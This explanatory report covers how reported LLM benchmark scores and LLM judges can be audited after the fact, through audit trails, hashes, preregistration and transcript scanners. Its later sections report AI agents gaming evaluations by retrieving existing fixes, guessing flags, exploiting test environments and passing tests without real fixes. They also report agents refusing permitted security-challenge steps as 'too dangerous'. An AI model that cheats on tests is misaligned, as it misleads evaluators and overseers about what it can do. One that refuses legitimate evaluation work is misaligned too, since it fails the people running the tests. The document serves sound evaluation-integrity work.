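# Auditing reported LLM evaluation results after the fact, and testing the reliability of LLM judges

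## What a reported score claims and how it can be checked

Developers, researchers and governments compare large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, largely by their scores on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The scores appear in launch announcements, on public leaderboards and in safety reports, and people who had no part in the testing rely on them when they choose a product or draft a regulation. An ex-post audit checks such a result after the test run has finished, by examining the stored records, repeating the run, or both.

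The grader is often itself an LLM, called an LLM judge. Anyone checking a score then has to examine both the evaluated model and the judge.

In a hypothetical report, Model X scores 72% on a 500-item test graded by an LLM judge. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes such reports as usually a flat triple of model, benchmark and score. It proposes replacing the triple with a path from the benchmark family down to the exact subset and scoring rule, because two results can share a label and still come from different questions. Even that path leaves out most of what happened during the run.

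### From prompt to percentage

The run starts with the harness, the software that sends test items to the model, collects its outputs and passes them to the grader. The harness inserts each question into a prompt template, a fixed wording that might tell the model to put its final answer on the last line. It then sends the prompt and a few settings to the model, usually on the developer's or a hosting company's server. These settings include temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is, and reasoning effort, which controls how much work the model does on a problem before it answers. The harness stores the text the model returns.

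The harness then builds a second prompt, for the judge. It contains the question, Model X's answer, a reference answer and an instruction to reply in a set format. The judge writes a few sentences of reasoning and ends with "correct" or "incorrect". Code then finds that word and records a 1 for "correct" or a 0 for "incorrect". After 500 items, the record holds 360 ones, which gives a score of 360/500, or 72%.

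The score also depends on many small decisions, such as how to handle a server timeout or a judge's reply that contains neither word, and whether the model gets one attempt per item or several. Suppose Model X solves an item on half of its attempts. Averaging over attempts gives it 0.5 for that item. Pass@4, which counts an item as solved if any of four attempts succeeds, gives it 1 − 0.5⁴ on average, or about 0.94.

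Official guidance on such decisions is recent. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a first draft for comment in January 2026, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union, followed in July with *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which asks evaluators to document the metric and how they combine attempts. It also notes that a model's outputs vary even at temperature zero, for instance because of how the provider's servers batch requests. Repeating the test on Model X with identical settings may therefore not produce exactly 360 correct answers.

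### LLM judges

Many tests need no judge. If the answer is "Paris", a line of code can compare it with the key. Scoring is harder when a right answer can be worded in many ways, or when a task such as "write a travel blog post about Hawaii" has no right answer. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE measure how closely an answer resembles a reference text, so they are a poor guide to open-ended answers. Recognising that two differently worded answers say the same thing requires a command of language, and LLMs are the best automatic tools for that.

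*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave LLM judging its usual name and studied it systematically. MT-Bench was a set of 80 multi-turn questions that the team wrote by hand, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and roleplay. Chatbot Arena was a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and voted for the better reply. The team wanted to match human votes, but collecting them was slow and expensive, so they tried strong LLMs, mainly GPT-4, as substitutes for the voters.

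The use of LLM judges spread quickly. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes an early successor, built from 500 hard Chatbot Arena prompts, in which GPT-4 compared each model's answer with a fixed baseline answer. Other groups trained models specifically for judging, including JudgeLM, PandaLM and Prometheus (*FairJudge*, 2026). In software engineering alone, *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025) counted one paper on the method from 2023, 15 from 2024 and 26 from the first eight months of 2025. By mid-2026, the NAAIMES guidance described automated grading as often done by an LLM.

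*From Generation to Judgment* (2024) describes LLM judging in general as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where a judge J receives n candidate answers and returns a result R, which may be a score, a ranking or a selection.

With a single candidate, the judge scores one answer on its own. In a sample prompt from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the judge writes out its reasoning, then rates the answer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. This takes little compute because each model needs only one pass. But as Zheng and colleagues point out, single scores can miss small differences between two answers and are likely to change if a different judge model is used.

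With two candidates, the judge picks the better answer or declares a tie. This suits matters of preference, where it is easier to say which answer is better than to score one out of ten. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so 10 models make 45 pairs and 100 make 4,950.

In either format, the judge can be given a reference answer or a rubric. A reference answer is useful for maths and factual questions, where the judge may not reach the correct answer on its own. A rubric is a grading scheme, ideally written with subject experts, that sets out what an answer must contain to reach each level. The judge in the invented example scores one answer at a time against a reference answer.

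A judge's preference can depend on whether it scores answers separately or compares them together. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) warns that a judge may give answer A a 5 and answer B a 4 when it sees them separately, but not prefer A when it sees them together. It may also prefer A to B and B to C but not A to C, in which case the three can't be ranked consistently.

### Six claims in one number

Whoever publishes the 72% asserts six things at once, the component claims of the score:

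1. The named model ran.
2. The run used the stated settings.
3. The report leaves out nothing relevant.
4. The judge graded the answers correctly.
5. The test items are sound.
6. The score means what the publisher says it means.

Any one of these can be false while the other five hold.

A name like "Model X" may cover several dated versions, and a provider can change its serving set-up without changing the name. Hosting companies sometimes serve a quantised copy, which stores the model's internal numbers at lower precision to save memory. NAAIMES lists quantisation, software bugs and misconfigured chat templates among the causes of degraded serving. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) adds that the endpoint, or address, through which outsiders reach a closed model can route requests through undisclosed components. The tester sees only the text the endpoint returns.

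A report can also misstate settings by accident. For example, the report on Model X might state default reasoning effort when an engineer had left the effort at maximum after an earlier experiment. The 72% would then come from a different and more expensive run than the one the report describes.

Omissions are harder to spot, because every published number may be true. Suppose the server timed out on 50 items and the publisher dropped them. Model X then got 324 out of 450 right, which is 72%. If the publisher had counted the timeouts as failures, the score would have been 324 out of 500, or 64.8%. Or suppose the publisher tried twelve prompt wordings on the same 500 items and reported only the best result. That is tuning on the items that produce the final score, which NAAIMES counts among the most common and consequential mistakes in this work. It advises evaluators to keep a separate set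 of items for tuning.

A score can look correct even when the judge has made grading errors. If the judge passed 30 wrong answers and failed 30 right ones, the errors cancel and the score is still 72%, despite 60 wrong verdicts. If it passed 40 wrong answers and failed 10 right ones, Model X actually solved 330 items, or 66%.

A judge that follows the answer key faithfully can also mark Model X's correct answers wrong if the key is wrong. Some questions are ambiguous, omit a fact the solver needs, or have two right answers when the key lists only one.

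The broadest claim is about what the score means. Publishers seldom report only that Model X answered 360 of these 500 questions correctly; they usually add that it reasons at graduate level. But the items may reward recall more than reasoning, or they may have been in the model's training data, a problem known as contamination, so that even a flawless set of items measures memory. The score also depends on which questions were chosen. If the 500 items are a random draw from a large pool of similar questions, the standard error of the 72% score is √(0.72 × 0.28 / 500), about two percentage points, and a 95% interval runs from roughly 68% to 76%. A rival at 74% is therefore not clearly better. The interval accounts only for the random choice of items, so it can't be used to tell whether the pool tests reasoning or recall.

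### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable to the degree that it gives the same result when repeated, and valid to the degree that it captures what it is said to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high is very reliable, but it shows the wrong weight every time. Someone who weighs 70 kilos will read 72 however often they step on it, so finding the error requires an outside reference, such as a known weight.

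An LLM judge that passes every confident-sounding answer can be consistently wrong. It might give Model X the same inaccurate score of 72% on every re-run. Random error is a different problem, as when a scale reads 67 one day and 73 the next for the same object. Averaging many readings reduces random error but leaves a constant error unchanged, so asking a judge ten times and taking the mean won't correct its bias toward confident-sounding answers. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues that reliability is also necessary but insufficient for whole benchmarks, since a benchmark can reproduce its score while covering too little of the ability it is meant to test.

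A scale that reads two kilos too heavy still shows which of two people is heavier, because it adds the same error to both. An LLM judge's error can differ between models. If the judge favours long answers, it raises a wordy model's score more than a terse one's, and the resulting ranking may be wrong.

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures an ability that can't be observed directly, such as reasoning. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) traces the concept to psychological tests of traits such as personality. One part of construct validity is content validity, which means that the test items represent all the important aspects of the ability. A 500-question test of scientific reasoning with 450 chemistry questions would lack content validity. Another part is that scores correlate with scores on tests of similar abilities and not with scores on other tests.

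### Checks before the run and after it

Some safeguards must be in place before the result exists. One is the sealed test, which keeps the items secret until the models are fixed. Cruz and Aji propose an olympiad of this kind, in which organisers seal the problems, entrants freeze their models, one harness runs every entry, and the organisers then release everything for inspection. They have not yet held one. One government programme already runs sealed tests. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) describes a service, launched in July with three tests, in which developers submit models to run on data that NIST does not release. Keeping the data secret does not widen what the tests cover, and NIST cautions in its *FAQs* against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks.

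A registered plan, or preregistration, fixes the method before testing begins. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) registered its full protocol on March 25, 2026, along with rules for which future models would count. It then ran its main test on the first eligible model released, so its method could not have been tuned to that model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, extends the idea to interpretation. It asks developers to report what results would have changed their conclusion, and whether they recorded this in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party.

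Both methods need a way to show that nobody altered the sealed file later, and a cryptographic hash provides one. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, any change gives a different one, and the fingerprint does not reveal the file's content. An organiser can publish the fingerprint before the test and the file afterwards, so that anyone can recompute the fingerprint from the file and check that it matches the published one.

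These commitments guard best against leaked questions and selective reporting. They do little about a faulty answer key or a poor judge, and Cruz and Aji concede that the shared harness may contain bugs. No one can seal a test retroactively, so a score already published can only be checked with an ex-post audit. An auditor of Model X might recount the stored verdicts, regrade a sample of answers by hand, read the items for errors, or send the items to the model again. The auditor cannot easily recover a run that the publisher never recorded.

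*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses "audit" in a wider sense, to mean third-party assessment of whole companies, covering their systems, practices and safety claims, based on deep access to non-public information. An audit of an evaluation result only checks whether a reported score, such as 72%, is right.

Replicating a finding means doing the work again to see whether the result recurs. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as consistent results from the same data and code, and replicability as consistent results from newly collected data. Re-running an LLM test has features of both, because the same code on the same 500 items still produces fresh outputs. An auditor may re-run a test as one piece of evidence. But if a second team writes 500 new questions and also gets 72%, it has supported the broader finding without checking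 the original run.

Meta-evaluation tests how reliable the judge is. Typically, researchers collect answers that people have already graded and measure how often the judge's verdicts match the human grades, sometimes with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa that corrects for chance agreement. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) surveys a variant in which another LLM reviews the judge's scores and reasoning, though that reviewer can share the judge's biases. A good meta-evaluation result does not settle an audit, because a judge that agrees well with people on most material may still have misgraded Model X if Model X writes in a style that the earlier answers did not include.

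## Audit trails and what published results disclose

An auditor needs the 500 individual verdicts to recount Model X's 72% score. They also need the model's answers to regrade a sample, and the prompts and settings to repeat the run. The stored record of these is called the run's audit trail. Evaluation software now saves much of it automatically, but few publishers release it with their scores.

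### What a usable trail holds

The table lists what an audit trail should contain so that outsiders can retrace a score. It draws mainly on the run description that Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) propose in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* and the shared results format that Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) define in *Every Eval Ever*.

| Field | What to store |
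|---|---|
| Model and date | Dated model version, the service or software that ran it, and the date of the run |
| Harness | Name, version and commit (the identifier of one exact state of the code) |
| Environment | Digest of the container image |
| Test items | Benchmark version, split, number of items, and an ID or hash for each item |
| Prompts | Full text of the system prompt and template |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, output limit, seed if available, attempts per item and how the score combines them |
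| Raw outputs | The model's complete reply to each item |
| Judge | Dated model version, prompt, settings and complete replies |
| Grades | The verdict on each item and the answer the harness extracted |
| Failures and retries | Errors, timeouts, refusals, dropped items and earlier attempts |
| Cost | Tokens, tool calls, running time and price |

Moghadasi and Ghaderi point out that two papers that used "gpt-4o" six months apart may have tested different models, because one model name can cover several versions. When a paper gives the run date, a reader can at least check the provider's changelog, if there is one.

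The harness can change a score by many points. Published MMLU scores for the model LLaMA 65B include both 63.7 and 48.8 on this multiple-choice knowledge test. Batzner and colleagues attribute the gap to different harnesses. For agents, which work through multi-step tasks with tools, the audit trail must also identify the scaffold, the program that runs the model in a loop and carries out its tool calls. On the agent benchmark CORE-Bench Hard, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% in the scaffold Claude Code and 42.2% in the scaffold CORE-Agent. The older Claude Opus 4.1 did better in CORE-Agent, scoring 51.1% there and 42.2% in Claude Code. Readers therefore can't correct for the scaffold by adjusting scores by a fixed amount.

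An agent's tools often run inside a container, a packaged copy of an operating system and its software. Developers usually refer to a container image by a tag such as "latest", but they can later attach the same tag to a different image. A digest identifies one exact version because it is a cryptographic hash of the image.

Even a correctly reported setting may not be the one that produced the outputs. Xue (2026), in *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation*, describes a harness that saved model replies for reuse but didn't include the temperature in their labels. A test at temperature 0.7 could therefore have reused replies generated at temperature 0, so Xue collected that set of responses again. An audit trail that keeps each raw request and reply with a timestamp lets an auditor spot such a mix-up.

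Raw outputs can also help explain why a model scored zero. In public records for Pythia, an open model, on one reasoning test, Batzner and colleagues found blank answers graded zero. When they ran the same model themselves, it produced answers, and some were correct. Missing grades can also mislead. The converter that turns results from lm-eval-harness, a widely used open-source harness, into the shared format marks an item wrong if it finds no numeric grade. An auditor can tell a missing grade from a wrong answer only by checking the original file.

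### A gain measured on two different splits

*From Output Quality to Auditability* (Qian and Ge, 2026) gives an invented example of what an audit trail can reveal. An AI research agent reports that its new method scores 58.1 on MATH, a benchmark of maths problems, which would be 5.8 points above the baseline's 52.3. The trail shows that the new method ran on one split (portion) of the dataset, named test, while the baseline ran on an outdated or mismatched split named test_v1.

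A reviewer who has only the written report might re-run the new method. In the example, this takes about 40 minutes of GPU time and gives 58.1 again, which seems to confirm the gain. But the 58.1 was already correct, so reproducing it doesn't reveal the flaw.

With a trail, the reviewer can check three claims separately: the method scored 58.1, the baseline scored 52.3, and the difference is an improvement. The trail contains the two stored scores, the two configuration lines that name the splits, and the identifiers of the run and code. The reviewer finds that the stored scores match the reported ones, but that the configuration lines name different splits, test and test_v1. Qian and Ge put the time for these checks at about three seconds and recommend doing such quick checks before attempting a reproduction.

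The mismatch undermines only the third claim. Both scores may be accurate and the new method may be better, but the evaluator has to run the baseline on the test set to find out whether it is.

Split names can mislead, since two names may refer to identical items and one name may cover different items after an update. Comparing hashes of each question and its reference answer, which Batzner and colleagues' format can store, shows whether the items are the same. If the two splits overlap, the auditor can recompute both scores on the shared items from the stored grades, without running either model.

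### How HELM, Inspect and One-Eval keep records

HELM (2025), Stanford University's evaluation framework, has a public folder for each run. The folder for a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite on the safety benchmark AIR-Bench 2024 contains eight files, all dated February 20, 2025. They include the run's specification (1.9 kilobytes); the prompts, reference answers and outputs (49 megabytes); the per-item statistics (29 megabytes); and the summary statistics (443 kilobytes). An auditor can download the per-item statistics and recompute the summary without access to the model.

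Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute, writes a log for every task it runs. According to Inspect's *Log Files*, the log records the model, settings, token use and errors, and the input, output, target and score for each item. By default, it includes the raw request and reply only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that failed. Inspect's *Log Viewer* also displays the code revision. One command turns a log back into a configuration file for repeating the run.

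Inspect records later changes especially thoroughly. Retrying a failed run creates a new log and leaves the old one in place. If someone corrects a grade with the editing function, the log keeps both the old and new values, along with the editor's name and any reason given. Inspect also records changes made to settings during a run.

Even so, an auditor should check more than the log's overall status. An operator who recovers a crashed run can mark the unfinished items as errors, and Inspect may then label the whole run a success. Unfinished items can distort a score as much as the dropped timeouts did in the Model X example.

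Shen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *One-Eval*, extend the audit trail to cover the choice of benchmarks. One-Eval is an LLM-based system that turns a plain-language request into a set of configured benchmarks. When a user asked to test broad general knowledge and some light reasoning, it proposed benchmarks including MMLU, the maths set GSM8K and TruthfulQA. The trail records this plan, the exact source of each dataset, the chosen split and the reason for it, and how the dataset's columns map to the harness's questions and answers. It also includes a trace for each item. For TruthfulQA, the trail shows that One-Eval used the validation split because the dataset has no test split, which the score alone would not show.

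A recorded choice can still be wrong. Shen and colleagues had One-Eval prepare evaluations for 100 requests without human correction, stopping before any model ran. It found candidate benchmarks for 99 requests but got the subset, split and column mappings right for only 85. One more failed at metric selection. The trail records the chosen split, so an auditor could find an error there, but Shen and colleagues did not test whether auditors do. Qian and Ge also warn that an LLM's explanation may not reflect how the system reached its answer. The auditor should therefore check the split directly instead of relying on the stated reason.

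### Shared schemas and missing fields

HELM, Inspect and lm-eval-harness store results in incompatible formats. Every Eval Ever converts all three into one schema, a fixed set of named fields, and collects the results in a public repository, which held more than 200,000 by May 2026. The project launched in February 2026, according to the EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*. In the same month Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, launched Community Evals, which shows scores on a model's page. A contributor can send a score to both, and the model's page then links to the full record.

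Contributors cannot overwrite a record once the repository has accepted it. Under the project's rules, a correction is added as a new record, and the old one stays with a pointer to its replacement. A retracted record also stays, with a flag and a short reason. No dispute had yet tested these rules. Both LLaMA 65B scores are valid records under the schema, each with the name of its harness, and the maintainers do not decide which is right.

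Batzner and colleagues required few fields so that the repository could accept existing results, and many of the optional fields are empty. On average across 31 source formats, 23% of records include the temperature, 23% the maximum output length and 27% the platform that served the model. The platform is missing or unknown in 98% of all records because most records come from a few large sources that omit it.

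Reuel and colleagues used the same repository to check how many results someone else could repeat. For an ordinary benchmark they required only two settings, temperature and maximum output length, yet 96.5% of results lacked at least one required field. For agent tests they also looked for the evaluation plan and the limits on the run, and found neither in any record. Developers disclosed less than outsiders did. For the 180 pairs of model and benchmark where both groups had reported scores, the developers' records contained none of the basic fields, and the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them on average.

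The two studies share a repository, so their figures do not independently confirm each other. A field may also be empty because the collecting software missed a setting that the publisher reported elsewhere, such as in a PDF appendix.

### An audit of twelve benchmark papers

Moghadasi and Ghaderi worked from the papers themselves. They had spent an afternoon trying to find out why two reports gave the same model scores about ten points apart on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The evaluations used different scaffolds, and neither report contained enough detail to show whether the scores were comparable.

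The audit covers twelve papers that introduced well-known benchmarks. Eight of the benchmarks are for agents, and four are older "classical" ones in which a model answers questions or writes short programs. A single auditor went through each paper and its code repository once and scored five fields, giving 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none. A paper's overall score is the average of the fields that apply to it.

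| Field | Needed for full marks | Agent papers (8) | Classical papers (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | Version, subset and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | Scaffold, prompt, tools, stopping rule and container digest | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Inference settings | Sampling method and attempts per item | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Token counts, price or running time | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failures | Counts by named category, linked to tasks | 0.31 | 0.62 |
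| Overall | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

According to the audit, none of the eight agent papers reported the cost of running the models or identified its environment by a digest. AgentBench scored highest, at 0.70, partly because it has a table counting each type of failure in each environment. SWE-bench and GAIA each scored 0.20. The agent average falls slightly, to 0.36, when the harness field is excluded. This contradicts Moghadasi and Ghaderi's suggestion that the field, which does not apply to the classical papers, lowers the agent average.

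These scores are rough. For two agent benchmarks, OSWorld and MLE-bench, the auditor read only the abstract and the code repository because the web version of each paper failed to load. The auditor would therefore have missed any cost figure in the body of either paper.

The marking was also uneven. The SWE-bench paper describes its sampling method and states that each model made one attempt per problem, but it got half marks for inference settings because it does not name the software that ran its open model. AgentBench omits the same detail but got full marks. Changing either mark would move the agent average by only about 0.01, but Moghadasi and Ghaderi accept that a second auditor could disagree on several cells. They also describe the twelve papers as a pilot, too few to represent the field.

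The audit scored only disclosure, and the auditor did not re-run any tests or regrade any answers. A careful experiment could therefore score 0.20 if its authors reported little, and a contaminated one could score 1.0 if its authors reported every setting. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements, although reading a paper and its repository would rarely expose a false statement about a run.

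### Why a hash does not date a plan

An audit trail usually comes from the people whose result is in question, and they can often rewrite it. Inspect's edit history, for example, records changes made through its editing functions, but someone can load a log, change a grade directly and save the file without leaving an entry.

Publishing a hash of a file makes later changes detectable, but it doesn't show what happened before the hash was published. This matters most for analysis plans, which guard against selective reporting only if they were written before the data was collected. Suppose a researcher collects the data, sees which comparison looks best, and then writes a plan that predicts it. The researcher hashes the plan, the tasks and the results, and lists their hashes in another file. An auditor who recomputes the hashes will find that they all match, because a hash depends only on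 a file's content, not on when it was written. The date in the plan and the file date on the researcher's computer don't help, since the researcher can change both.

Xue acknowledges this problem in the financial agents study. One part of the study tested how well two LLMs find planted errors in records of trades and tool use. Hashes link the analysis plan to the 300 tasks, and the release also includes the 600 responses. Xue says the hashes show that the released files agree with one another, but cannot show that the plan came first, because Xue could edit all the files and no third party had timestamped them. Xue therefore calls the design "internally hash-bound" and does not claim that it was preregistered.

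A researcher can show that a plan existed by a certain date by depositing it, or its hash, on a public blockchain or with an outside registry that records the date. The data could still be older than the plan. To rule that out, the researcher needs separate evidence of when they collected the data, such as the model provider's usage records. They could also test a model that did not exist when they registered the plan, as the p-hacking study described earlier did.

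## Inspecting transcripts and test items

A hash in the audit trail can show that nobody changed a file, but someone has to read the files to notice that an agent copied its answer from a website or that the answer key is wrong. Auditors read transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model did on each item, to learn how it reached its answers. They also read the test items, answer keys and graders to check whether the scores are correct.

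### How auditors read completed runs

For *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) analysed 6,390 transcripts of its own agent tests. Many such transcripts run to dozens of pages. That is too much for most teams to read closely, so they read a sample by hand and search the rest with software.

In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) recommend first deciding how to sample the runs. An auditor can use a random sample to estimate how common a behaviour is, or a targeted one to find problems faster. A targeted sample might include successes that took suspiciously few steps, runs that stopped close to a limit, or cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. Because the auditor chose these runs for looking odd, the share with problems is a poor estimate of the share among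 the rest.

The simplest software search looks for fixed phrases. It works well for standard error messages such as "command not found", but less well for behaviour that models express in many ways. Dubois and colleagues had this problem when they tested models on Cybench, a set of 40 security challenges in which an agent must find a hidden string called a flag. Scores were unexpectedly low, and a few transcripts showed agents refusing to continue because a step was "too dangerous". A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found some of these refusals but missed others that used different words.

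The team then used an LLM scanner, which is an LLM judge that grades an agent's conduct instead of its answer. The scanner's prompt defined four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal, and required the scanner to explain its choice and cite the numbered messages that supported it. Scanners sometimes report things that are not in the transcript, and the citations let a person check these reports quickly. Early versions of the scanner sometimes continued the security challenge instead of grading the agent's conduct.

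CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, described a similar process in 2025. It started with deliberately oversensitive scanners that, for example, flagged every internet search, then narrowed the rules after people read the flagged runs. Several models read each transcript, and their disagreements showed where a rule was unclear. False alarms fell when CAISI gave the scanners each task's intended solution, because an unusual route to the answer is often legitimate.

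People make the final decision about whether a case is cheating. CAISI staff checked every successful case of cheating that CAISI reported. An evaluator can discard a confirmed case or count it as a failure, and this choice can change the score a lot.

### Estimating false alarms and misses

Suppose a scanner reads 1,000 transcripts and flags 60 for cheating. A person checks all 60 and confirms 48. The scanner's precision, the share of its flags that are right, is 48/60, or 80%.

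Precision doesn't measure how much cheating the scanner missed. To estimate that, the auditor also has to read some of the 940 unflagged transcripts. Suppose they read 100 at random and find one case of cheating. That suggests about 9.4 missed cases among the 940, so the scanner caught 48 of roughly 57.4 cases. Its miss rate is 9.4/57.4, or 16%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of honest runs that it flags, is 12/(12 + 930.6), or 1.3%. One flag in five is still wrong because honest runs far outnumber runs with cheating.

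The miss rate is much less certain than the other figures. Even if the auditor had found no cheating in the sample of 100 unflagged transcripts, up to 3% of all unflagged transcripts could still contain cheating, at 95% confidence. That would mean about 28 missed cases and a miss rate of 37%. Dubois and colleagues advise auditors to check unflagged runs, but they list the right sample size as an open question. For their refusal scanner, they hand-labelled a quarter of the data, and the scanner's category matched the label on 99% of 400 samples. After studying the errors, they rewrote one category and retested the scanner on the same labels, so the second test was not independent.

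An auditor can also run the scanner on known cases of cheating and count how many it misses. AISI did this with examples its staff had found by hand. This method requires far less reading, but it probably understates the miss rate, since known cases tend to be easier to detect. For *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built programming tasks that made cheating easy and compared an LLM judge's verdicts with human review. The judge was highly effective at detecting unambiguous cheating.

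### What transcript audits found

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks and had GPT-5 read 2,184 transcripts from four of the benchmarks. On AssistantBench, a test of finding information on the web, they report eight cases in which an agent came across the benchmark's own answer online. That is under 0.5% of the 1,634 transcripts from the three benchmarks they kept in the analysis, though the share on AssistantBench alone must be higher. In at least two of the cases, the agent saw the answer but didn't use it. An auditor therefore has to read what the agent did after finding the answer before voiding a success.

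The fourth benchmark, TAU-bench Airline, had a more serious problem. Its official scaffold showed the model a few worked examples before each task, and the file of examples included items from the test. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after spending about $1,000 on the runs. They threw out every result from that scaffold, which removed 550 transcripts from the analysis.

The team also found faults that lower scores. In roughly 40% of failed tasks on the other three benchmarks, the agent ran into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file. The team could not tell how many of those tasks the agent would otherwise have solved, because finding out would have required replaying each run from the point of failure.

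People checked 116 runs that GPT-5 had flagged and found precision between 87% and 100%, depending on the benchmark. The checks covered whether agents followed instructions and verified their work, but not the question about cheating. The team did not estimate how often GPT-5 missed a behavior for any of the questions, because confirming that a long transcript doesn't contain the behavior takes much more work than confirming a flag.

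CAISI searched its old logs for successful cheating. On SWE-bench Verified, it had run five models once each on 498 tasks. Seven of those 2,490 runs (about 0.3%) passed by cheating. OpenAI's o3 twice looked up a later version of the code that already contained the fix, and o4-mini passed five tasks with changes that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the problem. Counting those five as failures would lower o4-mini's score by one percentage point. On Cybench, CAISI found four successes that relied on published solutions, three by GPT-5 and one by o3.

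Failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models in CAISI's Cybench data tried to guess a flag at least once, and none succeeded. On CVE-Bench, where an agent must exploit a particular software vulnerability, several models produced the required effect by other means, often on the same few tasks. When several models find the same loophole, the auditor should examine the task as well as the models.

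In July 2026, AISI reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that all five models it tested on security tasks tried to cheat. Each model had 475 runs, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of its runs, or about 67, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. This figure counts attempts, so it isn't comparable with CAISI's 0.3%, which counts only successes and comes from older models on a different test. AISI calls its results lower bounds because its scanner may have missed cases. It also reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has raised a score it has reported.

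### How flagged runs change a score

If cheating is rare, it makes little difference whether the evaluator discards the flagged runs or counts them as failures. It made a very large difference when METR (2026), a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often exploited its test environment, for example to obtain information about hidden tests. METR reports a "50% time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

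| Treatment of flagged runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tests measure reliably |

The figures for discarded runs come from R&D World's account of the evaluation. Counting the runs as failures assumes that Sol could not have solved those tasks honestly, which is doubtful. Counting them as successes treats the exploit as a solution. Discarding them removed the data for several of the longest tasks, which matter most for this estimate. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

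An audit by Cursor, which makes a coding tool, suggests how far the usual rule of failing every flagged success can understate a model's ability. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, reports that 63% of the successes of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on another coding benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, came from retrieving the existing fix. gmagazine adds that Cursor used an LLM to examine 731 runs without telling it which had passed, and that the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% after Cursor sealed the code history and restricted internet access. Failing all the flagged successes would have left a score of about 32%, so the model evidently could solve most of the flagged tasks without looking up the fix. Cursor sells a competing model and so has a commercial interest in the result, but the 73% score makes its rival look better than the 63% figure alone does.

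The flagged runs were still no evidence that the model could write those fixes. Showing that took a new run with the leaks closed.

### Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

A grader can give the wrong mark even when the transcript shows no cheating. In *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, ddkang describes an agent that had to calculate how long a route takes. The agent answered "45 + 8 minutes", and the grader of WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, accepted this although the right answer was 63 minutes. To catch such errors, auditors have to examine the test items and graders too.

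SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a bug and the code from before it was fixed, and must write a fix that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI built this version in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate problems. In February 2026 it announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

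OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required implementation details that a correct fix did not need. In 26, the tests checked for features that the problem description did not mention. For example, one description covered a single bug, but the problem's tests came from a change that fixed three.

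The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model often failed them. Any problem with impossible tests is bound to be in that group. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the rate for the whole benchmark would be 82/500, or 16.4%. A model that failed all 82 could then score at most 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. Choosing problems this way also tends to miss tests that are too lenient, because models usually pass those.

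OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too and retracted the recommendation. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter checked the instructions, tests and model attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of those to be broken, and a separate group of engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken. These are 27.4% and 34.1% of the 731 tasks. Neither group reviewed the 445 unflagged tasks, so both rates assume that those tasks are sound.

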